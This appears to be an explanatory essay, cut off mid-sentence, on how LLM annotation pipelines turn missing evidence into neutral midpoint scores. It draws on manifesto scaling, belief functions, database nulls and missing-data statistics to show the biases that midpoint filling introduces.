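# Absent evidence recorded as neutral scores in LLM annotation

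## How an annotation pipeline turns text into numbers

Text annotation means assigning labels or scores to texts under a fixed set of rules. A political scientist might use it to find parliamentary speeches that attack the courts, and an AI developer might use it to find chatbot answers that give harmful advice. Trained coders and paid crowd workers used to read such texts. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work, and they do many of the tasks well. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026) gave texts from 14 political science studies to 13 models and also coded the texts by hand. Recent models agreed with the three human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another.

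When a text contains nothing that bears on the question, the dataset still has a cell for the answer, and that cell often gets a number from the middle of the scale, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. This number is a default value, entered without a judgement based on evidence. It looks the same as the 3 that a careful reader gives to a middling text, so an analyst who later averages the column will treat both alike.

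Default values can enter at several stages of an annotation pipeline, the chain of steps that leads from a text to a finished dataset. Wang and Song (2026) give an example in *When the Text Is Silent*, where they had models screen job applicants from short notes. In one note, the applicant likes baking bread and has adopted a rescue dog. Using only the note, the model has to rate the applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10. Neither detail is evidence for or against suitability, so the note doesn't support any number on the scale.

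### From codebook to answer

An annotation pipeline starts with a codebook or rubric, which states what to measure and what each value means. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses a rubric for how specific a student's study goal is. A bare plan to prepare for the tutorial scores 0, one that names the day and promises to read the materials scores 1, and one that states there are five assigned articles to read scores 2. This rubric describes every value, but the leadership scale in the applicant task describes only its ends, where 1 means "not suitable" and 10 means "highly suitable". Because a 5 is undefined, it could mean that the applicant is moderately suitable or that the reader could not tell.

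A rating scale is an ordered set of permitted values, and its midpoint lies halfway between the lowest and the highest. On a scale of 1 to 10 the midpoint is 5.5, so a judge that may use only whole numbers has to settle for 5 or 6. Researchers often convert one scale into another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate the same sentences for toxicity on four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and put all the scores on the 1 to 7 range. For a scale that runs from *a* to *b*, the linear conversion is

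$$x' = 1 + 6\,\frac{x-a}{b-a}.$$

The conversion maps 0 on the −3 to 3 scale, 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale and 50 on the 0 to 100 scale to the same value, 4. But the models used these midpoints differently. On the −3 to 3 scale, their toxicity ratings averaged 0.31 points above those of human raters. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the likely reason is that a zero in the centre reads as "neutral". A harmless sentence rated 0 on this scale becomes a 4 after conversion, which looks like moderate toxicity.

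Some pipelines use pairwise comparison instead of single scores. The model sees two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) allows only three outputs, which are A or B for the better text and C for a tie. Two hobby notes would tie on leadership because neither contains evidence of it, while two seasoned managers might tie because they are equally good. Ties also arise when software compares scores that a model gave separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the model used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of response pairs tied. When the model compared pairs of this kind directly, it almost always picked one response, so many of the ties seem to have come from the coarse scale rather than equal quality.

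The rules then go into a prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with the text. Nakamura and colleagues built their prompt from seven parts, including a definition of each category, the classification rules and the exact wording of the labels. A model that scores or compares texts under such a prompt is called an LLM judge. The term comes from the testing of AI systems. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes how a strong model is used there to rate or rank other models' responses to approximate human preferences.

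An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fang and colleagues give the formula for the probability of each candidate:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*, *sᵢ* is a number the model computes for that token from the input (a higher number makes the token more likely), and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities always add up to one. If the prompt requires a digit and the note is about bread and a dog, some digit will still be the most probable. The formula has no separate term for whether the input contains evidence. A model can learn to favour an answer such as "cannot determine" in these cases, but only the prompt can make it a valid option.

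### From answer to dataset

A parser is software that turns the judge's answer into a value. This can be difficult because a judge may spell out the score as "two" or bury it in a paragraph of explanation. In *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text*, Thelwall (2026) selected 1,446 varied and difficult model-written reports that were supposed to grade journal articles from one to four stars. Some contain no grade, and others contain an invalid one, since smaller models may answer a request for stars with "95" or "4/5". Thelwall asked ChatGPT 4.1-mini to extract the grade or report that there was none, and it was right for 72.6% of the reports.

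Fang and colleagues recommend structured output, which makes the model fill in a fixed form with one whole number and a passage of reasoning. Other pipelines accept free text and search it for patterns. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries five patterns in turn, starting with a number in a box and ending with the last standalone whole number within the scale. If all five fail, it returns an empty value, which the analysis leaves out and counts as a parse failure.

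One item often yields several values, because the pipeline asks several judges, repeats the question or splits it into criteria. The aggregation step combines them. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge gives a yes or no on each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,v_j}{\sum_j |w_j|},$$

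where *v*ⱼ is 1 for a satisfied criterion and 0 otherwise, and *w*ⱼ is the criterion's weight. Averages can produce values that no judge gave. Two judges who rate the baker 1 and 9 produce a 5. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by LLMs, uses the median of three judges instead: if two judges give 1 and one gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is an in-between figure that matches nobody's verdict.

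The result goes into a dataset, usually as one column among many, for other people to use. A social scientist may enter it into a regression. A company may rank applicants by it. AI developers may use it to train a reward model, which learns from ratings or comparisons to predict how good a response is. Those predictions then guide the training of another model. Pairwise comparisons are central to collecting preferences, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while single scores matter more when an application needs an absolute judgement, as in reward modelling and grading student work.

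### Where a missing judgement becomes a number

The model itself may pick the number even when the prompt offers another answer. For an applicant's occupation, Wang and Song's prompt listed "cannot_determine" among the options, but one of their three models still sometimes filled in the occupation of a famous person with the same name. On rating scales, the risk is that the model picks a middle value. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for LLM judges, point out that direct scores can cluster on a single value such as 3 out of 5, and their standard prompt tells the judge not to choose middle options out of uncertainty. The prompt also provides a "not applicable" option, but only for questions the judge cannot answer, and gives missing attachments and garbled text as examples. The baker's note is complete and legible, so a judge could reasonably conclude that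 it should pick a number.

Other prompts do not let the model decline to give a score. One in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) requires exactly one whole number from 0 to 10 and nothing else. Wang and Song described the leadership rating only as a whole number from 1 to 10, and the typical rating for notes that mentioned only hobbies differed considerably among their three models. The form that Fang and colleagues use also requires a number, from 0 to 2, and has no field for "no score possible". A prompt can even dictate the score, as when Fang and colleagues instruct the judge to score an ambiguous or unclear goal at the lower end. That rule is defensible for their question, since an unclear goal is hardly a specific one. If it were applied to the applicant, it would record a lack of information as unsuitability.

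The judge may instead ignore the format and write that the note gives no basis for a rating. When the parser finds no score, some parsers insert a preset value. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a system that turned every unreadable answer into a row of 3s. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) held the models' answers fixed and measured how the choice of parsing rule affected benchmark results. A parser can also mistake another number for a score. If it takes the last whole number in range, it reads "I see no basis for a rating from 1 to 5" as a 5.

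Finally, the aggregation step may turn a refusal into a score, even when the judge declined properly and the parser recorded the refusal correctly. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework lets a judge answer "cannot assess" on any criterion, and the user chooses how to score that answer. By default the framework skips the criterion, but it can also count it as zero, count it as a failure, or give partial credit, which is 0.5 in their example. A leadership rubric might have three equally weighted criteria: the applicant has managed people, has run a budget and has settled a dispute. If the judge answers "cannot assess" on all three for the baker, partial credit gives a score of 0.5, which becomes 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, the midpoint. Skipping leaves no criteria to average, and the framework's formula then sets the score to 0, the lowest possible.

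The setting also matters when there is some evidence. If the note added that the baker manages a team of volunteers, the judge could mark one criterion as met but would still have no evidence on the other two. The same three verdicts would produce a score of 1.0 with skipping, 0.67 with partial credit and 0.33 with zeros, depending on one line in the configuration file.

### Recording where a score came from

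The 5 beside the baker's name could have come from any of these routes, or from a judge who read a different note and rated the leadership in it mediocre. No calculation on that cell can recover which one happened. To preserve that information, the pipeline has to keep the judge's full answer, the verdict on each criterion, or a second field that states how the value arose. Fang and colleagues recommend logging the prompt, the model, its settings, the score and the reasoning. But their example dataset for analysis holds only the conversation, one score from a model, one from experts, and the student's grade, so someone who receives only that file cannot find out how a score arose.

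Recording missing grades with a special code in the score column only partly solves the problem. Thelwall uses −1 for reports without a valid grade, which readers should not mistake for a number of stars. But software will include the −1 in an average unless someone removes it first, so two grades of 3 and one missing grade would average 1.67.

It is safer to record missing scores in a separate field. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested what LLMs know about the features of English and Kiswahili that matter for teaching children to read. When their parser could not read a multiple-choice answer, they sent it to an LLM judge for a second attempt. Every row in their results records whether the verdict came from pattern matching, the regular judges or this second attempt, or whether the item stayed unscored. They compute accuracy over scored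 rows only and report the number of unscored rows next to it.

The extra field let Lelièvre and colleagues check how many of the unreadable answers were correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the parser had read 103 of 137 English answers, and the second attempt recovered the other 34. Their reported counts imply that all 34 were correct. For Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, the second attempt recovered 40 answers, of which only 15 were correct. Giving every unreadable answer the same fixed score would have misjudged at least one of these models.

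That field describes how the software obtained a value, not whether the text supported it, so a 5 for the baker would count as properly scored if the parser read it without trouble. To cover this case, the judge must also report its evidence. In an essay-scoring prompt from *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), the judge must give the features observed in the essay, then the reasons that connect them to the rubric, and then the score. When the score is 0, the judge must also name a condition code, but the code sits inside the written reasons, so an analyst who keeps only the score column loses it. Rao and Callison-Burch require an explanation with every verdict, but they warn that LLM explanations are rationalisations after the fact and do not replace human review.

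## Four situations behind one middle score

A pipeline needs names for the possible reasons a cell has no judgement behind it, so that it can record which one applies. Suppose an LLM judge reads customers' reviews of a restaurant and rates, from 1 to 5, how fair each customer considers the prices. A 3 in the dataset can come from four situations.

A **neutral finding** is a middle score supported by evidence in the item. For example, a customer writes that the main courses were a bargain but the wine was absurdly expensive. If the codebook defines 3 as "mixed or average", the judge should give a 3.

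**No evidence** means that the question applies, but the item contains nothing that helps answer it. Another customer praises the soup and the waiter but never mentions price. The restaurant's prices are still either fair or unfair, but nobody can tell which from this review.

**Not applicable** means the question has no sensible answer for the item. If the judge has to rate the truthfulness of a poem about the moon weeping over a harbour, no score is right, because the poet isn't making a factual claim.

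A **failed score** occurs when the pipeline calls the judge but gets no usable value because of a refusal, a timeout or unreadable output. For example, a judge might refuse to rate a review full of insults, even though the customer complains about the prices in every line. The review contains enough evidence for a score, and another judge might well return a 1.

A pipeline that records a 3 for the silent review, the poem or the refusal is doing a midpoint fill. The situations call for different remedies:

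| Situation | Does the question apply? | Does the text contain evidence? | What would yield a real score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral finding | Yes | Yes, and it supports the middle | The 3 is already one |
| No evidence | Yes | No | More text about the same restaurant |
| Not applicable | No | No | Nothing, unless the question changes |
| Failed score | Unknown | Unknown | Another attempt or another judge |

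### Hard cases

A review with one compliment and one complaint is not always neutral. If a customer liked the cheap bread but had to pay twice for the same meal, the review still supports a low score. A 3 can also mean either "mixed" or "average", so a customer who found every price ordinary gets the same score as the one who found the food cheap and the wine expensive. An analyst who needs to separate mixed opinions from lukewarm ones needs a second variable, even if every score is based on evidence.

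Whether a review contains evidence depends on how much inference the codebook allows. "We'll save it for anniversaries" hints at high prices, but it could also mean the restaurant is a long drive away. Wang and Song told their models to use only what a text states or clearly implies. Under that rule the anniversary remark probably doesn't count as evidence of price, though two careful coders could disagree.

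Poems can sometimes be rated for truthfulness. In one sonnet, Keats has Cortez staring at the Pacific from a peak in Darien, and a judge could object that Balboa led that expedition. The wording of the question also matters. For the weeping moon, "How truthful is the author?" has no sensible answer, but the answer to "Does the author make a false factual claim?" is no.

A reply such as "I can't rate the prices because the customer doesn't mention them" looks like a refusal but correctly reports that there is no evidence. This is an abstention, an explicit answer that no score can be given. A pipeline that treats every answer without a number as a failure will retry, perhaps until some judge guesses. Two situations can also occur together. If the judge times out on the poem, a second attempt fixes the timeout, but the question still does not apply.

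### Two manifestos that score zero

Political scientists met this problem long before LLMs. The Manifesto Project has trained coders split party manifestos into short statements and assign each statement to one of 56 policy categories. According to Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, the dataset then covered more than 3,000 manifestos from over 650 parties, and hundreds of studies relied on it. Its left-right index treats 13 categories as left and 13 as right:

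$$\theta = \frac{R-L}{N},$$

where *R* and *L* are the numbers of right and left statements and *N* is the number of all statements. Take a manifesto of 1,000 statements with 50 on each side. It scores (50 − 50)/1,000 = 0. A second party writes 1,000 statements about farming, culture and technology, none of which fall into the 26 categories. It scores 0/1,000, which is also 0. The first party has argued both sides, while the second has left no evidence of where it stands.

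Partial silence also pulls the index towards the middle. Lowe and colleagues describe a manifesto with 200 statements, 100 of them right-wing and none left-wing, which scores 0.5. If the party adds 50 statements on unrelated topics, the score drops to 0.4, as if the party had moved to the left.

Dividing by *R* + *L* instead of *N* removes this effect, since the score stays at 1 however many unrelated statements the party adds. For the manifesto without any left or right statements, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the analyst at least has to notice the problem. But the formula also gives a party with five right statements and no left ones the same score as a party with 500 right statements and no left ones.

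Lowe and colleagues therefore propose a scale based on the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\theta_L = \log\frac{R+0.5}{L+0.5}.$$

The added 0.5 stabilises estimates from small counts. For the two manifestos, the formula gives log(50.5/50.5) and log(0.5/0.5), which both equal 0. The second estimate comes entirely from the added constants. Lowe and colleagues warn that a 0 on their scale is not necessarily centrist, since the centre depends on where the parties in a country stand.

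The difference shows up in the uncertainty. Their approximate variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{R+0.5}+\frac{1}{L+0.5},$$

which is about 0.04 for the manifesto with 50 statements on each side and 4 for the one with none. They offer this approximation only for about ten or more left and right statements, so the 4 is just a rough indication. An exact calculation from the same starting assumptions gives a clearer picture. Consider the share of right statements that the party would produce if it wrote at length about left-right issues. For the first party, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. For the second it runs from 0.15% to 99.85%, which rules out almost nothing.

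Lowe and colleagues computed the intervals for their published dataset by resampling, which redraws statements many times and measures how much the estimate varies. Simple resampling fails for the second manifesto. Every redraw contains no left or right statements, so the estimate is 0 each time and the interval shrinks to a single point. This party's position would appear to be the most precisely measured, even though the analyst knows the least about it.

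Lowe and colleagues also measure how important an issue is to a party, using log((*R* + *L* + 1)/*N*). This gives −2.3 for the first manifesto and −6.9 for the second, so an analyst who keeps both columns can tell the two apart.

Some researchers would not call the second zero a mistake. Ian Budge and others who developed the index held that parties mostly endorse the same goals and compete by what they emphasise, so ignoring left-right issues is informative about a party. Lowe and colleagues assume instead that a party has a position on an issue even when it writes about other things. I find Lowe and colleagues' view more convincing for positions on a single issue, because a party can have firm views on immigration and still campaign on hospitals.

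Whether a manifesto counts as silent also depends on the two lists of categories. Environmental protection is on neither list, so a green party that writes about nothing else scores 0. Däubler and Benoit (2022), in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, applied a Bayesian model to hand-coded manifesto data to learn how specific policies relate to left and right, assuming as little as possible in advance about what belongs on each side.

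### Balance and weight of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the general distinction in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 book on probability. The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight of the argument depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. The two manifestos have the same balance and very different weights. Keynes was unsure how much importance to attach to weight, and he thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a limited set of cases. Counting statements is a crude measure of weight, because a party that repeats one slogan 50 times has not supplied 50 pieces of evidence.

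One could justify filling in the midpoint by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. For the review that never mentions price, each score from 1 to 5 then gets a probability of 0.2, and the average is 3.

The result depends on how someone describes the possibilities. On the five-point scale, the probability of fair prices (a 4 or 5) is 0.4. If the codebook offers "unfair", "average" and "fair" instead, it is one third, although nobody has learned anything about the restaurant. Midpoints shift too. If a meal costs between 10 and 40 euros, the midpoint is 25 euros. But the same information means that 40 euros buys between one and four meals, and the midpoint of that range is 2.5 meals, or 16 euros each.

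Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that a probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the prices should have the same degree of belief in "4", in "5" and in "4 or 5". Probabilities cannot behave this way unless they are zero, because the probability of "4 or 5" is the sum of the other two. Defenders of indifference can answer that a codebook fixes the scale, so the choice of description is no longer arbitrary, and that a person who has to bet needs some number. This is a fair defence of using equal odds to make a decision, but it doesn't justify storing the result as a measurement of what the customer wrote.

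Belief functions distinguish ignorance from equal odds. Shafer (1981), in *Two Theories of Probability*, illustrates them with the history of his own house. An elderly neighbour hesitantly reported that it had once been the office of a small quarry. Shafer commits 0.2 of his belief to the report and none to its denial, because he has no evidence against it. He leaves the other 0.8 uncommitted, whereas Bayesian theory would require him to divide all of the probability between the report and its denial.

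For the silent restaurant review, the belief in fair prices is 0, the belief in unfair prices is 0, and the whole amount is uncommitted. For the mixed review, suppose the cheap food alone would justify a belief of 0.6 in fair prices and the expensive wine alone a belief of 0.6 in unfair ones. Dempster's rule, which Shafer uses to combine independent evidence, multiplies the amounts. The product 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 stands for the contradiction that prices are both fair and unfair, so the rule discards it and rescales the rest:

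$$\text{fair} = \text{unfair} = \frac{0.6\times0.4}{1-0.36} = 0.375, \qquad \text{uncommitted} = \frac{0.4\times0.4}{1-0.36} = 0.25.$$

The two reviews now have different records, but both come out at 0.5 if someone turns each record into a single probability by splitting the uncommitted part evenly.

Discarding the contradiction is controversial. Suppose one doctor gives 99% to a brain tumour and 1% to meningitis, while another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to meningitis. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow. The initial numbers are also hard to justify. Shafer calls them products of intuition and claims only that his theory is as good as the Bayesian one for organising judgements.

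### What a distribution keeps and a single score loses

Bayesians can reply that probability handles the difference well enough if one looks at the full distribution. The distribution of the party's right share is a narrow peak around 50% for the manifesto with 50 statements on each side, but is spread over the whole range for the manifesto with no statements on either side. New evidence also changes the second estimate more. If each party adds five right statements, the estimated share rises from 50% to 52% for the first party and to 92% for the second.

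This reply answers the charge that Bayesians must confuse ignorance with balanced evidence. It does not fully answer Norton, because even a wide distribution assigns definite probabilities. Before anyone has read a relevant sentence, the distribution used in the calculation above gives a probability of one third that the second party's right share is below 25%. A uniform distribution would give one quarter. Some philosophers avoid choosing a single distribution by representing ignorance with a family of them.

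Pipelines rarely store a distribution, which is the more pressing problem for a dataset. Suppose a careful judge gives the mixed review a probability of 0.9 for a score of 3 and 0.05 each for 2 and 4, and gives the silent review 0.2 for every score from 1 to 5. Both distributions have a mean of 3, but their standard deviations are 0.32 and 1.41. If the pipeline stores only the mean, both reviews are recorded as 3, and no later calculation on those scores can distinguish them.

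Adding more scores to the column does not reveal which 3s mean no evidence. If 100 of 1,000 reviews are evenly mixed about price and 300 never mention it, the column contains at least 400 identical 3s. Someone who knew these counts, which the column does not record, could work out that a 3 from this group has a 75% chance of meaning no evidence, but could not identify the 300.

Storing the standard deviation alongside the mean would distinguish the mixed review from the silent one. The poem and the timeout would still need labels, because the poem has no true truthfulness score to estimate and a timeout provides no information about the mean or the spread.

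Database designers have argued over such labels for decades. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model behind most modern databases, proposed two kinds of null, the marker for a missing value. One is for values that are applicable but missing, such as a supplier's price that nobody has entered yet. The other is for values that are inapplicable, such as the name of an unmarried employee's spouse. Neither counts as a number, so if a program adds 5 to a missing price, the result is still missing. Codd also wanted different rules for changing them. Anyone allowed to edit the column could fill in the price, but replacing an "inapplicable" mark would take special permission.

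Codd's opponents preferred default values, where a designer picks an ordinary value such as "???" to stand for a missing city. Codd objected that a search for suppliers outside London would then return every supplier whose city is unknown, including those that might be in London. He accepted defaults where the context determines the answer. For example, if a bank clerk leaves out the branch code, the system can take it from the terminal the clerk is using. When a review doesn't mention price, nothing in the context suggests that prices are average, so a score of 3 isn't justified in the same way.

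Two marks are still too few for LLM annotation. The poem fits "inapplicable", but the silent review and the refusal would both be marked "missing but applicable", even though a second attempt could help only with the refusal.

### When silence is evidence

Sometimes an omission does reveal something. A health inspector who finds mice in a kitchen will almost always report them, so a report without mice is good evidence that there were none. Bayes' rule shows how good:

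$$\frac{P(\text{mice}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{no mice}\mid\text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{mice})}{P(\text{no mice})}\times\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{mice})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{no mice})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often a writer stays silent when the fact is true and when it is false. Suppose 20% of kitchens have mice, so the starting odds are 0.25. The inspector reports mice in 95% of the kitchens that have them and never reports mice that aren't there. If a report doesn't mention mice, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/1 = 0.05, so the odds fall to 0.0125, a probability of about 1.2%.

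A diner rarely sees the kitchen, so a review that doesn't mention mice is almost no evidence that the restaurant has none. If only 10% of diners would mention mice in a restaurant that has them, the likelihood ratio is 0.9, and the probability of mice falls only from 20% to 18%. The same omission in the inspector's report is strong evidence that there are no mice.

The inspector's omission supports a score near the clean end of the hygiene scale and the diner's supports no score, so neither justifies a middle score. A codebook that lets judges draw conclusions from omissions should therefore specify which kinds of document this applies to and what score to give. The 95% figure also needs evidence, such as a set of old reports on kitchens where someone later confirmed mice. It holds only for complete documents, because a pipeline that cuts off long reports after the first page may remove an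 inspector's description of mice on page two.

### Supported by the text or true of the world

A filled-in 3 can happen to be right. The restaurant whose customer wrote only about soup may have average prices, and checking its menu would then confirm the score, even though the review didn't support it. Wang and Song call support by the text "evidential validity" and distinguish it from factual truth; a label can have either without the other.

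Their experiment includes both mismatches. Some texts give a celebrity's name to an ordinary person, such as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. "Plumber" is then the valid label, although the celebrity is not a plumber. Other texts contain no information about work. One mentions only that Sheryl Crow likes walking and has a vegetable patch. For that text, GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that sometimes filled in a famous namesake's occupation, chose entertainment, which is true of the singer but has no support in the text beyond the name.

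The codebook asked for the occupation that the text states or implies, so the correct answer was "cannot determine". The name does give some evidence about who the text describes, since few people are called Sheryl Crow and one of them is very famous. By the likelihood reasoning above, the guess about her identity is sensible. A researcher who wants that guess can ask for it, as long as the dataset presents it as a separate variable.

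Checking labels against the facts will not reveal the substitution. When the texts gave no evidence of occupation, age bracket or country, the model still assigned a specific label to the celebrity names 359 times, and 354 of these labels matched the celebrity's entry in Wikidata, a public database. Wang and Song point out that human coders may also miss the error, because a coder who recognises the name can make the same inference.

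## What missing-data theory says about filling in the midpoint

Statisticians call replacing a missing value with a substitute imputation. Midpoint fill imputes a constant, so every gap gets the same number regardless of what else the dataset records about the item. Missing-data theory assumes that each gap has a true value that wasn't recorded. This is reasonable when scoring fails, for instance when a judge refuses to score a restaurant review that does discuss prices. Under this assumption, one can calculate how far a column with filled-in 3s differs from the true values.

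### Why scores go missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three categories. The textbook section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that every data point in Rubin's theory has some likelihood of being missing, and that the categories differ in what that likelihood depends on.

Scores are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) if every item has the same chance of losing its score. This would happen if an outage deleted the judge's answers for a random 30% of reviews.

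Scores are *missing at random* (MAR) if the chance that a score is missing depends only on things the dataset records. Suppose the judge times out more often on long reviews, but among reviews of equal length, timeouts are unrelated to what customers think of the prices. The missing scores are then MAR if the dataset records each review's length. The name is misleading, because the gaps do follow a pattern.

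Scores are *missing not at random* (MNAR) if the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even among items with the same recorded data. If the judge refuses to score reviews full of insults, and customers who feel cheated write more insults, then 1s will be missing more often than 4s. Recording the number of insults in each review might make the scores MAR.

An analyst can sometimes rule out MCAR, for instance by finding that the judge failed on 10% of short reviews and 50% of long ones. But the analyst can't in general separate MAR from MNAR using the dataset alone, because that would require the missing scores, and so has to argue from how the failures arise. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) simulated gaps of all three kinds in benchmark results and listed both rate limits and safety refusals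 under MCAR. A rate limit, which blocks calls when a user sends too many, can be MCAR, but a safety refusal rarely is, because it depends on what the text contains.

### The error in the average

Let *p* be the share of items without a score, *s* the mean of the real scores, *h* the mean of the scores hidden behind the gaps, and *m* the midpoint. The true mean is (1 − *p*)*s* + *ph*, and the mean after filling is (1 − *p*)*s* + *pm*. The difference between them is the bias:

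$$\text{bias of filling} = p\,(m-h).$$

Deletion, which drops the items without a score, reports *s* as the mean. Its bias is

$$\text{bias of deletion} = s-\big[(1-p)\,s+p\,h\big] = p\,(s-h).$$

Suppose the judge scores 70% of the reviews on a scale of 1 to 5, with a mean of 4, and fails on the other 30%. Filling gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7 and deletion gives 4.0. Which is closer to the truth depends on the hidden scores:

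| Mean of the hidden scores | True mean | Error after filling (3.7) | Error after deletion (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Filling therefore beats deletion whenever the hidden mean is closer to 3 than to 4, which could easily happen if the judge mostly refuses angry reviews. The filled value is exactly right only if the hidden scores average 3. The pipeline records a 3 because it is the middle of the scale, without any evidence that it is the hidden average.

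### Variances, correlations and slopes

A filled column mixes real scores, which vary, with a block of identical 3s. Its variance is the average variance within these two parts plus the variance between their means. If the real scores have variance *v*, this gives

$$\text{variance after filling} = (1-p)\,v + p\,(1-p)\,(s-m)^2.$$

With *v* = 1 in the restaurant example, the variance after filling is 0.7 × 1 + 0.21 × 1 = 0.91. The first term shrinks the variance because the 3s are all the same. The second term increases it when the real scores lie far from the midpoint. If every real score were a 5, the variance after filling would be 0.21 × 4 = 0.84, so customers who agreed completely would seem to disagree.

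Filling in the midpoint also makes the average look more certain than it is. The usual 95% confidence interval around a mean of 3.7 runs from 3.64 to 3.76 for 1,000 reviews, and from 3.69 to 3.71 for 100,000. If the true mean is 4.0, the larger dataset only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. Missing scores create an identification problem because each new batch of reviews has gaps too.

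Filling also weakens relationships with other variables. Let *x* be the average bill at each restaurant, recorded for every review, *y* the true price score, and *y*\* the score after filling. If scores are missing completely at random, then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Cov}(x,y^*) &= (1-p)\,E[xy]+p\,m\,E[x]-E[x]\big((1-p)\,E[y]+p\,m\big)\\ &= (1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y).\end{aligned}$$

The midpoint cancels out of the covariance, so filling the gaps with 1s would shrink the covariance by the same factor. With 30% of scores missing, a regression slope that should be −0.10 points per extra euro on the bill becomes −0.07. A correlation of −0.50 becomes about −0.37, because filling changes the variance as well as the covariance.

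The result is different when the price score is the explanatory variable, for example in a regression that predicts whether customers return. Dividing the shrunken covariance by the new variance multiplies the true slope by

$$\frac{v}{v+p\,(s-m)^2},$$

which is 1/1.3, or about 0.77, in the example. If the real scores happened to average exactly 3, this slope would not shrink at all.

Filling can also create a relationship where none exists. Suppose the judge rates prices and service in one call, so that a failure leaves both cells empty. Among the scored reviews, the two ratings are unrelated, and each has mean 4 and variance 1. After filling, 30% of the reviews have a 3 in both columns, while the rest average 4 in both. This alone produces a covariance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 × 1 = 0.21 and a correlation of 0.21/0.91, or about 0.23.

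### Differences between groups

Comparisons between groups are especially vulnerable, because judges may fail more often on one group than on another. Suppose English and Finnish reviews both have a true mean of 4, including the hidden scores. The judge fails on 10% of the English reviews and 40% of the Finnish ones. Filling then gives

$$0.9\times4+0.1\times3=3.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times4+0.4\times3=3.6.$$

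Filling in the midpoint creates the entire gap of 0.3. When two groups have the same true mean, among both scored and hidden items, the gap equals the difference in their failure rates multiplied by the distance between that mean and the midpoint. Deleting the hidden items would give both groups a mean of 4.0.

If both groups had a true mean of 2, filling in the midpoint would give means of 2.1 for English and 2.4 for Finnish, so the group with more failures would look better. Filling can also hide a real difference. If the true means were 3.67 for English and 4 for Finnish, both groups would average 3.6 after filling.

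Such unequal gaps occurred in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to political personas. Some responses discussed an issue without stating a rating, and this happened more often for conservative than for liberal personas. Filling those gaps with the midpoint would have pulled the conservative averages further towards the centre of the scale.

### Deletion and weighting

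Deletion is the default in many statistical packages, including SPSS, SAS and Stata. The textbook section *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* notes that deletion gives unbiased means, variances and regression weights under MCAR, but shrinks the sample. It can also work under MAR in some situations, according to *Handling missing data in clinical research* (Heymans and Twisk, 2022). For example, if the judge's failures depend only on the length of a review, a correctly specified regression of price scores on length remains valid after deletion, but the overall mean does not, because the remaining sample has too few long reviews.

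Weighting corrects that imbalance. Suppose the 1,000 reviews are half short and half long. The judge scores 450 short reviews with a mean of 4.5 and 250 long ones with a mean of 3.1, which gives 700 scores with a mean of 4.0, as before. A short review has a 90% chance of a score, so each scored one gets a weight of 1/0.9 and stands for about 1.1 reviews. Each scored long review gets a weight of 1/0.5 and stands for two. The weighted mean is

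$$\frac{450\times\frac{1}{0.9}\times4.5+250\times\frac{1}{0.5}\times3.1}{1000}=3.8.$$

The weighted mean of 3.8 is the true mean if scores are missing at random given length. If the judge also fails more often on the angriest of the long reviews, 3.8 is still too high. Weighting also requires that every kind of item has some chance of a score. If the judge refuses every review in one language, no scored review can represent them.

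A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing scores. For each item it starts from the prediction, and for scored items it adds the weighted prediction error:

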